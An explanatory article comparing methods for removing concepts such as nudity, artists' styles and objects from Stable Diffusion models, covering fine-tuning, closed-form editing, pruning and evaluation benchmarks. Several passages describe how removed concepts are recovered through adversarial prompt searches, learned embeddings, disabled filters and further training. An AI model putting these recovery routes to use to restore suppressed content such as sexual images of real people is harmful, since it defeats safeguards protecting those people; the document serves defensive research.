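# Removing concepts from generative models: pruning and editing compared with fine-tuning

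## What removing a concept means, and three ways to do it

Concept removal means changing a trained generative model so that it no longer produces one kind of content, such as an art style, a person's face, an object or nudity. Researchers also call it concept erasure, concept ablation or concept unlearning. Most of their work is on text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture, especially Stable Diffusion, a family of models from Stability AI. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and run or alter the model on their own computer.

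The fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski's name had appeared in more image prompts than Leonardo's or Picasso's, according to Harrison Dupré, in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*. In autumn 2022, he and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models. That November the company released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and prompts for his style stopped working. Stability AI's founder attributed this to a change in how the tool encodes data and said the company had not filtered the artists out, as Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*. Willison (2022) identified the change as a new text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers. The next year a user published a LoRA (low-rank adapter), a small file of extra weights that plugs into the model, to restore the style. Its maker called the result imperfect but "close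 enough".

Version 2.0 may have removed only the link between Rutkowski's name and his style. The LoRA doesn't settle this, because training on his paintings could teach the style to a model that never had it. We can only guess unless we know which part of the model does what.

### How a text-to-image model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it makes pictures by removing noise. In training, developers take an image, add a known amount of random noise, and have a neural network predict the noise. The network works on a compressed version of the image, written $z$, and a separate decoder expands the finished result into pixels. With $\epsilon$ for the true noise, $z_t$ for the noisy image at step $t$ and $c$ for the encoded prompt, training minimises the squared error

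$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, subtracts part of that prediction and repeats, typically for about 50 steps.

A text encoder turns each word or word fragment in the prompt into a vector. These vectors enter the denoising network, called a U-Net after its shape, through its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, convert a text vector $c$ into a key $W_k c$ and a value $W_v c$. Each position in the image has its own query vector. The layer compares this query with all the keys to calculate each word's weight at that position, then adds up the values using those weights.

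Other layers shape the content without taking the prompt as input. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) illustrated this with two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt with the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only in that picture, while self-attention, which passes information between image positions, contributed in both. The U-Net also has feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. One matrix expands the position's vector into a longer list of activations, and a second matrix, $W_2$, combines them into the output. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these layers.

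Guidance is the last piece. At every step the network makes two predictions, $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ with the prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{blank}}$ without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\epsilon_{\text{used}} = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} + \alpha\,[\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}}], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The term in brackets is the prompt's effect on the prediction. If a change to the weights makes the two predictions equal for the words "Van Gogh", those words no longer affect the picture. But the network may still be able to finish a half-drawn Van Gogh.

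Some newer models have no U-Net. FLUX.2, whose safeguards Black Forest Labs describes in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), is a rectified flow transformer, which predicts a direction from noise towards an image. A removal method that targets particular U-Net layers must be adapted before it can work on these models.

### Why developers change a trained model

The obvious alternative is to delete the unwanted images from the training data and train again. Stability AI did this for nudity in Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours on a dataset of five billion images. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues then tested the model on the 4,703 prompts of a public benchmark for inappropriate images. A nudity detector still flagged 417 pictures from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Users also complained that picture quality had dropped, but retraining takes so much compute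 that the experiment is hard to repeat, and nobody could confidently attribute the drop to the filtering.

Retraining is even less practical when requests arrive one at a time. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) start from the position that every creator should be able to opt out of a large model at any time. Retraining would then require a full training run per artist, whereas their method takes about five minutes per concept.

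Filtering the output takes little compute and can work well on a hosted service, where the developer controls the filter. When the weights are released, users can turn the filter off. The first Stable Diffusion, for example, came with a filter that censored sexual images, but people could disable it because the code was public. In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) still give the same two reasons for removing concepts directly: retraining is too expensive, and users get round filters easily.

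Black Forest Labs does all of these things. It filters the training data, fine-tunes the model in several rounds before release to suppress certain concepts, and supplies filters to whoever deploys it. The fine-tuning matters because the company cannot withdraw every copy once the weights are out. In a test of nearly 4,000 prompts by the testing firm Cinder, the fine-tuning cut the rate of sexual images of real people and of children by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions of the same models. The test measured only the response to prompts, not what happens when somebody trains the model further, as Rutkowski's imitator did.

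### Concepts and single training examples

Concept removal overlaps with an older field, machine unlearning, which developed around the European "right to be forgotten" and aims to remove the influence of particular training examples. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) call this data unlearning and note that, unlike concept removal, it has a standard of success. The ideal result is the model that would have been trained on the same data without the deleted examples.

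Their experiment on celebrity portraits had the narrow goal of stopping a model from reproducing one portrait. They took a model trained on 30,000 faces, added noise to one of those faces, and let the model restore it. Before unlearning, the restored face scored 0.87 for similarity to the original. After 60 steps of their training method, it scored 0.36, averaged over six people treated one at a time, and the model's general image quality did not suffer. Removing a *person* would mean that no prompt produces that face in any pose, including poses that no training photograph shows.

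Retraining a model without a concept is not a usable standard for removing it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues note that a model may have learned nudity or a painter's manner from a large and unknown subset of its data, so nobody knows which images to delete. Even deleting all of them might not be enough. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a model never trained on a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him, because generative models combine what they have learned in new ways. They therefore separate the *removal* of training data from the *suppression* of outputs. Concept removal, despite its name, belongs with suppression, because its success depends on what the model produces rather than on what it was trained on.

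A developer who has to delete one person's photograph cannot rely on a concept-removal method. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) points out that such methods do not precisely remove an individual example while preserving related content. The two tasks do overlap, since Kumari and colleagues also used their concept method to stop a model from reproducing memorised images, but they had to describe each image by the prompts that generate it.

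Concept removal, unlike data unlearning, also requires deciding what the model should draw instead. Kumari and colleagues pair each target concept, the one to be removed, with a replacement called the anchor concept. For "Grumpy Cat" the anchor is "cat", and for Van Gogh paintings it is paintings in general. Everything else the model could draw before is retained content, which the removal should not damage.

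### Fine-tuning, closed-form editing and pruning

Fine-tuning continues the model's training with a new goal. The developer writes a loss, a number that is high when the model still responds to the target concept, and gradient descent adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower it. In a common version, which Kim and Qi (2025) set out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the loss compares the new network's prediction for the target prompt with the original network's prediction for the anchor prompt:

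$$\min_\theta \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{target}}, t) - \epsilon_{\text{original}}(z_t, c_{\text{anchor}}, t)\|^2$$

The developer can train the whole U-Net or only some of its layers. For their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues trained only the cross-attention layers to remove the effect of an artist's name. They trained the other layers to remove nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

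Closed-form editing replaces a few matrices with new ones that come straight out of a formula. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, apply it to $W_k$ and $W_v$, the two cross-attention matrices that convert the prompt. At its simplest the problem looks much like the one above:

$$\min_W \|W c_{\text{target}} - W_{\text{original}}\, c_{\text{anchor}}\|^2$$

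$W$ is a single matrix and the expression inside the bars is linear in it, so this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, whereas a whole network has to be improved step by step. The method, UCE, adds a second sum that holds the output steady for a list of concepts to preserve. To remove the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, UCE assigns her name the keys and values that belonged to "art". The calculation takes less than a minute and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

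Pruning removes a concept by setting the weights that matter most to it to zero, whereas engineers usually prune the weights that matter least, to make a network smaller. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) looks for the concept's weights in the second matrix of the feed-forward layers. It runs the model on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", and scores each weight by its size and by how strongly its input fires. It then selects weights that rank high for the Van Gogh prompts and score higher there than for the plain ones. A mask zeroes the selected weights, which make up about 0.12 per cent of the model's total. The method uses no training and no anchor in the sense of a new answer to teach. The model draws whatever the remaining weights produce.

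These families overlap. SalUn, which Kim and Qi class as fine-tuning, begins much as pruning does, by finding the weights with the most influence on the concept, but then retrains those weights instead of zeroing them. Pruning can also use training to choose what to remove. It gives every weight or neuron a switch with a value between 0 and 1, trains the switches by gradient descent on a removal loss while the weights stay fixed, and then rounds each switch to 0 or 1.

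The labels depend on who assigns them, as with MACE, a 2024 method for removing many concepts at once. Kim and Qi list it under closed-form editing. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) groups it with methods that weaken the concept in cross-attention, including one that Kim and Qi call fine-tuning. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) calls it a hybrid, which seems right, because MACE uses LoRAs and merges them with a closed-form solution. Asking which weights a method changes and how it finds their new values is more useful than asking which category it belongs to.

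Activation steering falls outside all three families. It leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the network's intermediate results while it generates an image. Wu and colleagues see the ability to switch steering on and off as an advantage. It is also a drawback when the weights are released publicly, because anyone who downloads them can leave steering off.

### Avoidance and destruction

Two models that both fail to draw a dog can be very different internally. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which a removal might work. In avoidance, the change steers the model away from a concept that it can still produce, usually by interfering with how the prompt guides generation. In destruction, the change makes the model unlikely to produce the concept, whatever the input. The prompt may still guide generation towards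 a dog, but images of dogs are now improbable under the model, so it produces something similar instead.

If a diffusion model returns a garden for the prompt "a photo of a dog", it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or the word "dog" may now work no better than random letters as a prompt. Lu and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with the prompt "asdf hjasfk". A model given this prompt still returns a coherent picture, because it removes noise whether or not the prompt is usable. The missing dog therefore shows only that this prompt no longer produces one. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to try to elicit the concept without using its name.

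The 2023 ESD paper described its removal as permanent, and safe even against a user who has the weights. But a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues tried other ways of producing the removed concept and classified ESD as avoidance. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau worked on both papers.

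## Setting the target and the tests before changing the model

A developer who wants to remove dogs from a model must first decide whether puppies count as dogs, whether the model should still draw wolves, and what it should draw when somebody asks for a dog. The developer should also choose the tests before changing the model, because changing the test can affect the result as much as changing the removal method.

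### The target and its replacement

A target concept needs to be defined by a list of words. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, count "kitten" and "tabby" as part of the target "cat" and test them separately from the name. They used ESD, the fine-tuning method, to remove ten objects in turn. Afterwards a classifier still recognised the object in 24.5 per cent of images when the prompt used its name, and in 50.5 per cent when it used a synonym. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, also translate their prompts into five other languages. They leave out everyday objects because they think nobody could realistically remove something as general as cars.

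The anchor concept determines what users get in place of the removed one. Zhang, Fan and colleagues showed this in *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) by removing objects one at a time and classifying what the model drew instead. ESD pushes the model away from the target without naming a replacement, and its pictures mostly had no clear object. The classifier usually labelled them "sea" or "trees". SalUn, which swaps the target for a randomly chosen concept, produced 11 different kinds of object.

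Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Roots Beneath the Cut* that editing methods are highly sensitive to the choice of anchor, and that finding the best one would require searching every concept the model has learned. In practice, people choose a sensible anchor by hand. Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt for every method that needed an anchor. This treats the methods alike but may disadvantage those designed to use an anchor close to the target concept.

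ConceptPrune has no anchor, but it depends on a similar choice. It compares the target prompts with plain prompts, and the choice of plain prompts determines which weights it keeps.

### What to protect

The protected list should include close relatives of the target as well as unrelated content. Amara and colleagues use four kinds of relative:

- things that look similar, such as tigers when the target is cats
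- artists with a similar style, such as Cézanne for Van Gogh
- members of the same family, such as koi for goldfish
- the other half of a familiar pair, such as the moon for the sun

A list of related concepts written by hand will miss some. Moon and colleagues instead take the 100 dictionary words that the image-and-text model CLIP places closest to the target. For Pikachu, these include "banana" and "lemon", presumably because of the colour. Some methods for removing Pikachu also damaged the model's images of bananas.

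Some methods, including UCE, take a list of concepts to preserve as input. The test should then include concepts that are not on the list, since an edit that preserves tigers may still impair the model's ability to generate lynxes. For nudity, Wu and colleagues protected "person", "dog", "car", "pizza", "train" and "bench", and also tested general image captions. Little on their list is close to nudity, so a developer with real users would want to add swimwear, breastfeeding and classical sculpture.

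A prompt can also combine the target with things the model should still draw. If Pikachu is the target and someone asks for Pikachu on a bicycle beside a lake, the bicycle and the lake should still appear. Moon and colleagues call this selective alignment, and they use a vision-language model to check whether the image contains everything in the prompt except the target.

### Who will hold the model

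Users of a hosted service can usually only type prompts, and the developer can filter both the prompts and the pictures. Attackers can still try adversarial prompts, which they find by running a computer search for inputs that bring the concept back. Kim and Qi list several attacks, such as Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, that search with a text encoder and without using the diffusion network. An attacker can run the search on their own computer and paste the result into the service.

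Some services accept inputs besides text, such as an existing picture or an embedding, a vector that replaces part of the encoded prompt. The benchmark M-ErasureBench tests erasure methods with learned embeddings and with starting noise recovered from an image. According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), many methods that pass with text prompts fail on these inputs.

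People who have the weights can do all of this without filters. They can also calculate exactly how each change to a prompt affects the network's output, train the model further, or change individual weights. Kim and Qi describe access to the diffusion network as rare in real-world scenarios, which is true of hosted services but not of Stable Diffusion. A developer who plans to release weights therefore needs to test whether further training restores the concept, while a hosted service can skip this test unless customers may fine-tune the model.

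### What each measure records

**Classifier accuracy** is the share of images in which a separate network recognises a given concept. It should be low for the target and high for retained content, but papers name and count it differently. Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" is the share of images that still show the target, so lower is better, despite the name. The "unlearning accuracy" in *UnlearnCanvas* is the share that no longer show it, so higher is better. The same is true of the "concept erasure rate" in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (Yang, Cao and Xu, 2024).

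Classifiers also make mistakes, especially about style. Zhang, Fan and colleagues found that a classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, identified the style of 85.4 per cent of real paintings but only 56.7 per cent of generated ones. Results also depend on how many of the classifier's top predictions count. When Chavhan and colleagues attacked a model from which ESD had removed Van Gogh's style, the attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time if Van Gogh had to be the top prediction, and 76 per cent if he only had to be in the top three.

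**CLIP similarity** measures how well a picture matches a text. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. It should fall for the target and stay high for retained content. Because it scores the whole prompt, a picture made for "a dog in Van Gogh style" can score well just because it shows a dog. It can also conflict with a classifier's results. One variant of Wu and colleagues' method cut the classifier's recognition of Van Gogh from 32.9 to 11.2 per cent, yet the pictures matched the Van Gogh prompts better than before. The name is also ambiguous, since Kim and Qi use "CLIP score" for plain similarity, while Chavhan and colleagues use it for a separate measure of removal, where higher is better.

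**FID** (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features in the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score means the two sets of images are more alike. Researchers usually generate images from the captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and compare them with either the real photographs or the unmodified model's images. The two comparisons can rank methods differently. In Moon and colleagues' tests, MACE looked slightly better than UCE against real photographs, scoring 13.3 to UCE's 13.8 (the unmodified model scored 13.2). But MACE had changed the output more than UCE had, scoring 4.6 against the unmodified model's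 images to UCE's 3.4.

COCO captions mostly describe ordinary scenes, so a model can lose every concept related to the target and still have a good FID. FID also depends on sample size and tends to rise when it is computed on fewer images. Many papers use 30,000 captions, but *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses sets of 1,000 and 10,000.

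**Attack success rate** is the share of attempts in which the removed concept reappears, so lower is better. It depends on how hard the attacker tries. Yang and colleagues let the search add five word fragments to each nudity prompt and refine them for 40 rounds. A low rate means that this search failed, but a longer one might succeed. Some authors, such as Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) in *eval-unlearn*, also apply the term to ordinary prompts, which involve no attack.

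**Change after further training** is the target's classifier accuracy after a fixed amount of extra training, minus its accuracy before. A smaller change is better. The extra training can use unrelated material, to measure resurgence, or examples of the concept, to measure relearning. A relearning figure, like the Rutkowski LoRA, is hard to interpret on its own. The tester should at least report the number of images and training steps, and ideally give the same training to a model that lacks the concept.

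**Resource use** covers computing time, memory and storage. Even these measurements vary with the set-up. UCE took 434 seconds in *UnlearnCanvas* and about six seconds in Moon and colleagues' tests.

### Why percentage reductions cannot be ranked

Most papers on removing nudity use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the same 4,703 prompts on which the ESD paper compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. They generate pictures before and after the removal and run a nudity detector called NudeNet on the results. A lower count is better. Three studies of pruning report the following, where P-ESD is Yang and colleagues' pruning version of ESD:

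| Study | Method | Stable Diffusion version | What it counts | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavhan and colleagues | ConceptPrune | 1.5 | Prompts that gave nudity | 796 | 47 | 94.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | P-ESD | 1.4 | Exposed body parts | 817 | 19 | 97.7% |
| Zhang, Ding and colleagues | ConceptPrune | 1.5 | Nudity detections | 461 | 74 | 83.9% |

The two ConceptPrune results are ten points apart, even though Zhang, Ding and colleagues say that they followed the original settings, so a lead of about four points doesn't show that P-ESD is better than ConceptPrune. Results for UCE vary even more. It removed 86 per cent of the nudity according to Chavhan and colleagues, 79 per cent according to Wu and colleagues, and 70 per cent according to Yang and colleagues.

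Dividing by the starting count does not remove these differences. Suppose a model produces 100 nude pictures with three exposed body parts in each, and after the removal produces 30 with one in each. The number of pictures has fallen by 70 per cent and the number of body parts by 90 per cent. The result also depends on which body parts are counted. Armpits, bellies and feet make up more than half of the 817 that Yang and colleagues counted.

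Baselines can differ even when papers count the same unit on the same model version. Wu and colleagues also counted body parts on version 1.4 and found 612, compared with 796 in the ESD paper. Detector settings and random starting noise could both contribute to the gap. Chavhan and colleagues' baseline of 796 may not come from the version they pruned, because it exactly matches the ESD paper's figure for version 1.4. If they took it from there, their 94.1 per cent compares a pruned version 1.5 with an unpruned version 1.4.

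I2P is also a weak test of nudity removal. Moon and colleagues note that, in the dataset's paper, NudeNet gave only 2.8 per cent of the images a nudity probability above one half. Most of the 4,703 prompts are therefore of little use for checking whether a removal worked. Comparing methods fairly requires running them all on the same model, with the same prompts, random seeds and detector settings.

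### The shared benchmarks

Shared benchmarks are meant to provide those common conditions. *UnlearnCanvas* covers 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. Zhang, Fan and colleagues took 400 photographs, converted each into all 60 styles with a commercial tool, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. Every image has both a style and an object label, so researchers can measure two kinds of damage separately. If the target is a style, in-domain retain accuracy covers the other styles and cross-domain retain accuracy covers the objects. The styles are easy to tell apart, and a classifier identifies 98 per cent of them in generated images. The drawback is that the model learned these styles recently and from a tidy dataset, unlike Van Gogh's style, which it learned in its original training.

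The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* is closer to the requests a company might receive. It covers ten celebrities, ten artists, ten items of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content, with 16,000 prompts for each concept. It tests removal, image quality, damage to related concepts, performance in other languages, resistance to adversarial prompts, and computational efficiency. Amara and colleagues' EraseBench has over 100 concepts and concentrates on the four kinds of related concept.

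None of the three includes ConceptPrune or P-ESD in its comparison, and neither does *eval-unlearn* (September 2026). It tests twelve methods with nine measures, nearly all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and has a public leaderboard for nudity. It uses Kim and Qi's categories, which don't include pruning, but it accepts any saved model, so a developer could use it to test a pruned one. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) does compare ConceptPrune with ESD and UCE, but its benchmark, EvalIGMU, covers only nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes.

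A second gap is that neither *eval-unlearn* nor the three older benchmarks measure resurgence or relearning. *UnlearnCanvas* comes closest, with a test that removes six styles one after another and checks whether the earlier ones return. Anyone planning to release weights will have to add the training tests themselves.

### A scorecard

The scorecard below keeps the results separate because a single combined score can hide trade-offs between methods. Amara and colleagues combine three scores with a harmonic mean, which gives UCE 60.0 and MACE 61.7 for artists' styles. Despite these similar scores, MACE suppressed reworded requests for the target better, while UCE kept more of the similar artists. Each row needs the same test before and after the removal, except cost, which has no "before" value.

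| | What to record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Erasure** | Target accuracy for the name and its synonyms (lower is better) | | |
| **Retention** | Accuracy on close relatives and unrelated concepts (higher); FID on COCO captions (lower) | | |
| **Other inputs** | Attack success rate, with the type of attack and its search budget (lower) | | |
| **Further training** | Rise in target accuracy after training on unrelated images, and on examples of the target (lower) | | |
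| **Cost** | Time, memory and storage, with the hardware (lower) | n/a | |

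## Removing a concept by fine-tuning

Most fine-tuning methods for removing concepts minimise the same kind of loss. The developer gives the network a noisy image $z_t$ and the target prompt, and penalises the distance between its prediction and a chosen value $y$:

$$\min_\theta \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{target}}, t) - y\|^2$$

In ordinary training, $y$ is the noise that the developer added to the image. To remove a concept, the developer instead sets $y$ to the prediction that the fine-tuned model should make, usually computed with a copy of the original model. The methods differ in how they choose $y$, which weights they train and what they add to protect retained content.

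### Steering away from the target

ESD starts from a rule about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want an image $x$ to become less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with the concept $c$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the removal. A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities, but its noise prediction gives the direction in which $\log P$ changes fastest, up to a known factor. So the next step is to take the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to $x$. By Bayes' rule, $\log P(c \mid x)$ equals $\log P(x \mid c) - \log P(x)$ plus a constant, which gives

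$$\nabla \log P_{\text{new}}(x) = \nabla \log P(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P(x)]$$

The first gradient on the right corresponds to the prediction without a prompt, and $\nabla \log P(x \mid c)$ to the prediction with one. Replacing gradients with predictions gives the ESD target:

$$y = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}}]$$

Consider one of the thousands of numbers in a prediction. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, so the prompt adds 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, so after training the prompt lowers the number by as much as it used to raise it. Guidance magnifies this reversal: at a guidance scale of 7.5, the program used $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$ before training and uses $0.2 - 7.5 \times 0.3 = -2.05$ afterwards, provided the prediction without a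 prompt hasn't changed.

The training needs only the concept's name, not example images. At each step, the model being trained partly generates an image from the target prompt. A frozen copy of the original model makes its two predictions for that partly generated image, and gradient descent moves the prediction of the model being trained towards $y$.

A larger $\eta$ removes more of the target concept but also does more damage to other concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues removed nudity with $\eta = 1$, they eliminated 83 per cent of cases and reduced accuracy on ten kinds of object by 7 per cent. With $\eta = 10$, these figures rose to 92 and 34 per cent.

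The effect partly carries over to other wordings. The same researchers removed paraphrases such as "Famous Tower in Paris" and then asked for the Eiffel Tower by name. The tower appeared in 38 of 100 images on average, compared with 79 before the removal.

*All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for turning the target into completely unrelated content, which fits the *UnlearnCanvas* classifier's outputs of "sea" and "trees". *CRCE* (2025) adds that the loss does not account for other concepts, whether or not they are related to the target. For example, when the target is dogs, nothing in the loss trains the model to keep drawing wolves.

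### Steering towards an anchor

Concept ablation (Kumari et al.) sets $y$ to the model's prediction for the anchor prompt. If the model in the example above predicts 0.4 for "a cat", 0.4 becomes the target for "a Grumpy Cat".

The loss again comes from a probabilistic objective, which is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of pictures for the two prompts. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ. Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution with a fixed spread and a mean that depends linearly on the predicted noise, so matching the noise predictions matches the distributions.

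To remove Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 captions containing the word "cat" and generated 1,000 images from them. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each caption, added noise to the image, and trained the model to predict the same noise for both captions. To save memory, they took the prediction for the "cat" caption from the network being trained instead of a frozen copy. This works only if that prediction changes little during training. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", they added the ordinary training loss on cat pictures to keep the prediction stable.

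They also tried pairing the caption "Grumpy Cat" with pictures of random cats and training as usual, so that $y$ was the true noise. This took 200 steps instead of 100 and worked less well on characters such as Nemo and R2D2.

It also matters which images are noised during training. ESD uses pictures of the target, while concept ablation uses pictures of the anchor. After concept ablation had removed Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting. Training on pictures of the target instead could suppress famous paintings too and worked slightly better for styles, but when the target was a specific character, it did more harm to related concepts.

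The exact anchor made little difference when removing Grumpy Cat, since "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae" both worked. *All but One* argues that the loss also affects nearby concepts, and Kumari and colleagues did see slight damage to Monet's style after removing Van Gogh's.

A third option, used by SDD (Safe self-Distillation Diffusion), is to make the target prompt behave like an empty one. This is the ESD formula with $\eta = 0$, which gives $y = 0.2$ in the example.

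### Which weights to train

Gandikota and colleagues use two versions of ESD. ESD-x, which they use for artists' names, trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which they use for nudity, trains the rest of the U-Net. ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and had little effect on other painters. ESD-u also removed some of his style from the other painters' pictures. In a small study, 13 people rated how likely a picture was to be by a given artist, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 3.21 for the original model to 1.12 after ESD-x.

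ESD-u removed nudity better than ESD-x did. On the sexual prompts in I2P, classifiers flagged 35 per cent of the original model's images. With $\eta = 3$, ESD-x reduced this to 23 per cent and ESD-u to 12 per cent. Gandikota and colleagues also used ESD-u to remove ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, a classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2 to 12.6 per cent on the removed object and from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent on the other nine. Churches were the hardest to remove, with accuracy still at 54.2 per cent, because the model sometimes dropped the crosses but kept the buildings.

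*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes that removing nudity requires training layers outside cross-attention. With SDD's loss, training the cross-attention layers alone reduced nudity far more than ESD-x did. The paper suggests that ESD's negative guidance may be the weakness. If so, the advice to use ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity applies to ESD's choice of $y$, not to fine-tuning in general.

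It's also unclear how much more damage ESD-u does than ESD-x. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) prefers ESD-x because ESD-u can significantly degrade other concepts. But when Lu and colleagues removed ten objects and three styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy on unrelated concepts was almost the same, at 71.3 per cent for ESD-x and 70.4 for ESD-u. The extra damage may be mostly to closely related concepts, such as other painters, which an average over unrelated concepts would miss.

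Training too little of the model can leave the concept recoverable. When Kumari and colleagues changed only the text embedding of the target's name, the model still generated Grumpy Cat if the name was slightly misspelled. Training the cross-attention layers prevented this.

### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Gradient ascent uses no $y$. It increases the ordinary training loss on pictures of the target, so the model gets steadily worse at removing noise from them. The model can get worse in many ways, and most of them also make it worse on similar pictures. Kumari and colleagues tried a version that capped the loss and penalised large changes to the weights. It still harmed related concepts more than concept ablation did, and with longer training the model began to produce noise.

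Task vectors reverse the procedure. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to become *better* at the target, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta)$$

If the extra training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtracting that change from the original weight with $\lambda = 1$ gives 0.47. The developer can try several values of $\lambda$ without training again. However, the subtraction also reverses anything else the copy learned from those pictures, such as their backgrounds.

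In Lu and colleagues' tests, task vectors and gradient ascent both removed the target concept thoroughly but did a lot of damage to others. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 60.4 per cent after task vectors and 52.2 per cent after gradient ascent, well below the figures for either version of ESD.

### Training only selected weights

Training fewer weights can limit the damage. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calculates the gradient of the ordinary training loss on pictures of the target, then trains only the half of the weights with the largest gradients. The fine-tuning loss matches the model's prediction for the target to its prediction for a different concept, and a second term continues ordinary training on retained images.

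The choice of weights does matter. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a random half of the weights instead, in a small model trained on tiny photographs, some pictures turned to noise and other classes deteriorated. The evidence that SalUn beats ESD is weaker. When ten objects were removed from Stable Diffusion one at a time, a classifier still recognised the removed object in 0.2 per cent of SalUn's images and 0.6 per cent of ESD's. But the ESD paper reports 12.6 per cent for the same ten objects, so the set-up clearly affects the result by more than the small difference between the two methods.

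SalUn damaged image quality much more than ESD when removing nudity. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured an FID of 33.6 for SalUn, 18.2 for ESD and 16.7 for the unmodified model.

*Scissorhands* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) erases the concept first and then repairs the model. It scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. It then replaces the highest-scoring weights with random numbers. Pruning would leave those weights at zero, whereas *Scissorhands* retrains the whole model to lower the loss on retained images and raise it on the target.

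Repairing the retained content can also restore the target. Wu and Harandi therefore remove any part of a training step that would reduce the loss on the target. For example, if a model has two weights, and the gradient is (3, 1) for the repair and (1, 0) for the target, the step uses (0, 1). The first weight doesn't change because the repair would move it in a direction that also reduces the loss on the target.

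Scissorhands removed nudity well. The detector found no exposed sensitive content in 1,000 images generated from four explicit one-word prompts. Wu and Harandi acknowledge that keeping image quality high is still difficult. Tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues support this, with an FID above 100 after Scissorhands removed nudity and 68.0 after it removed churches.

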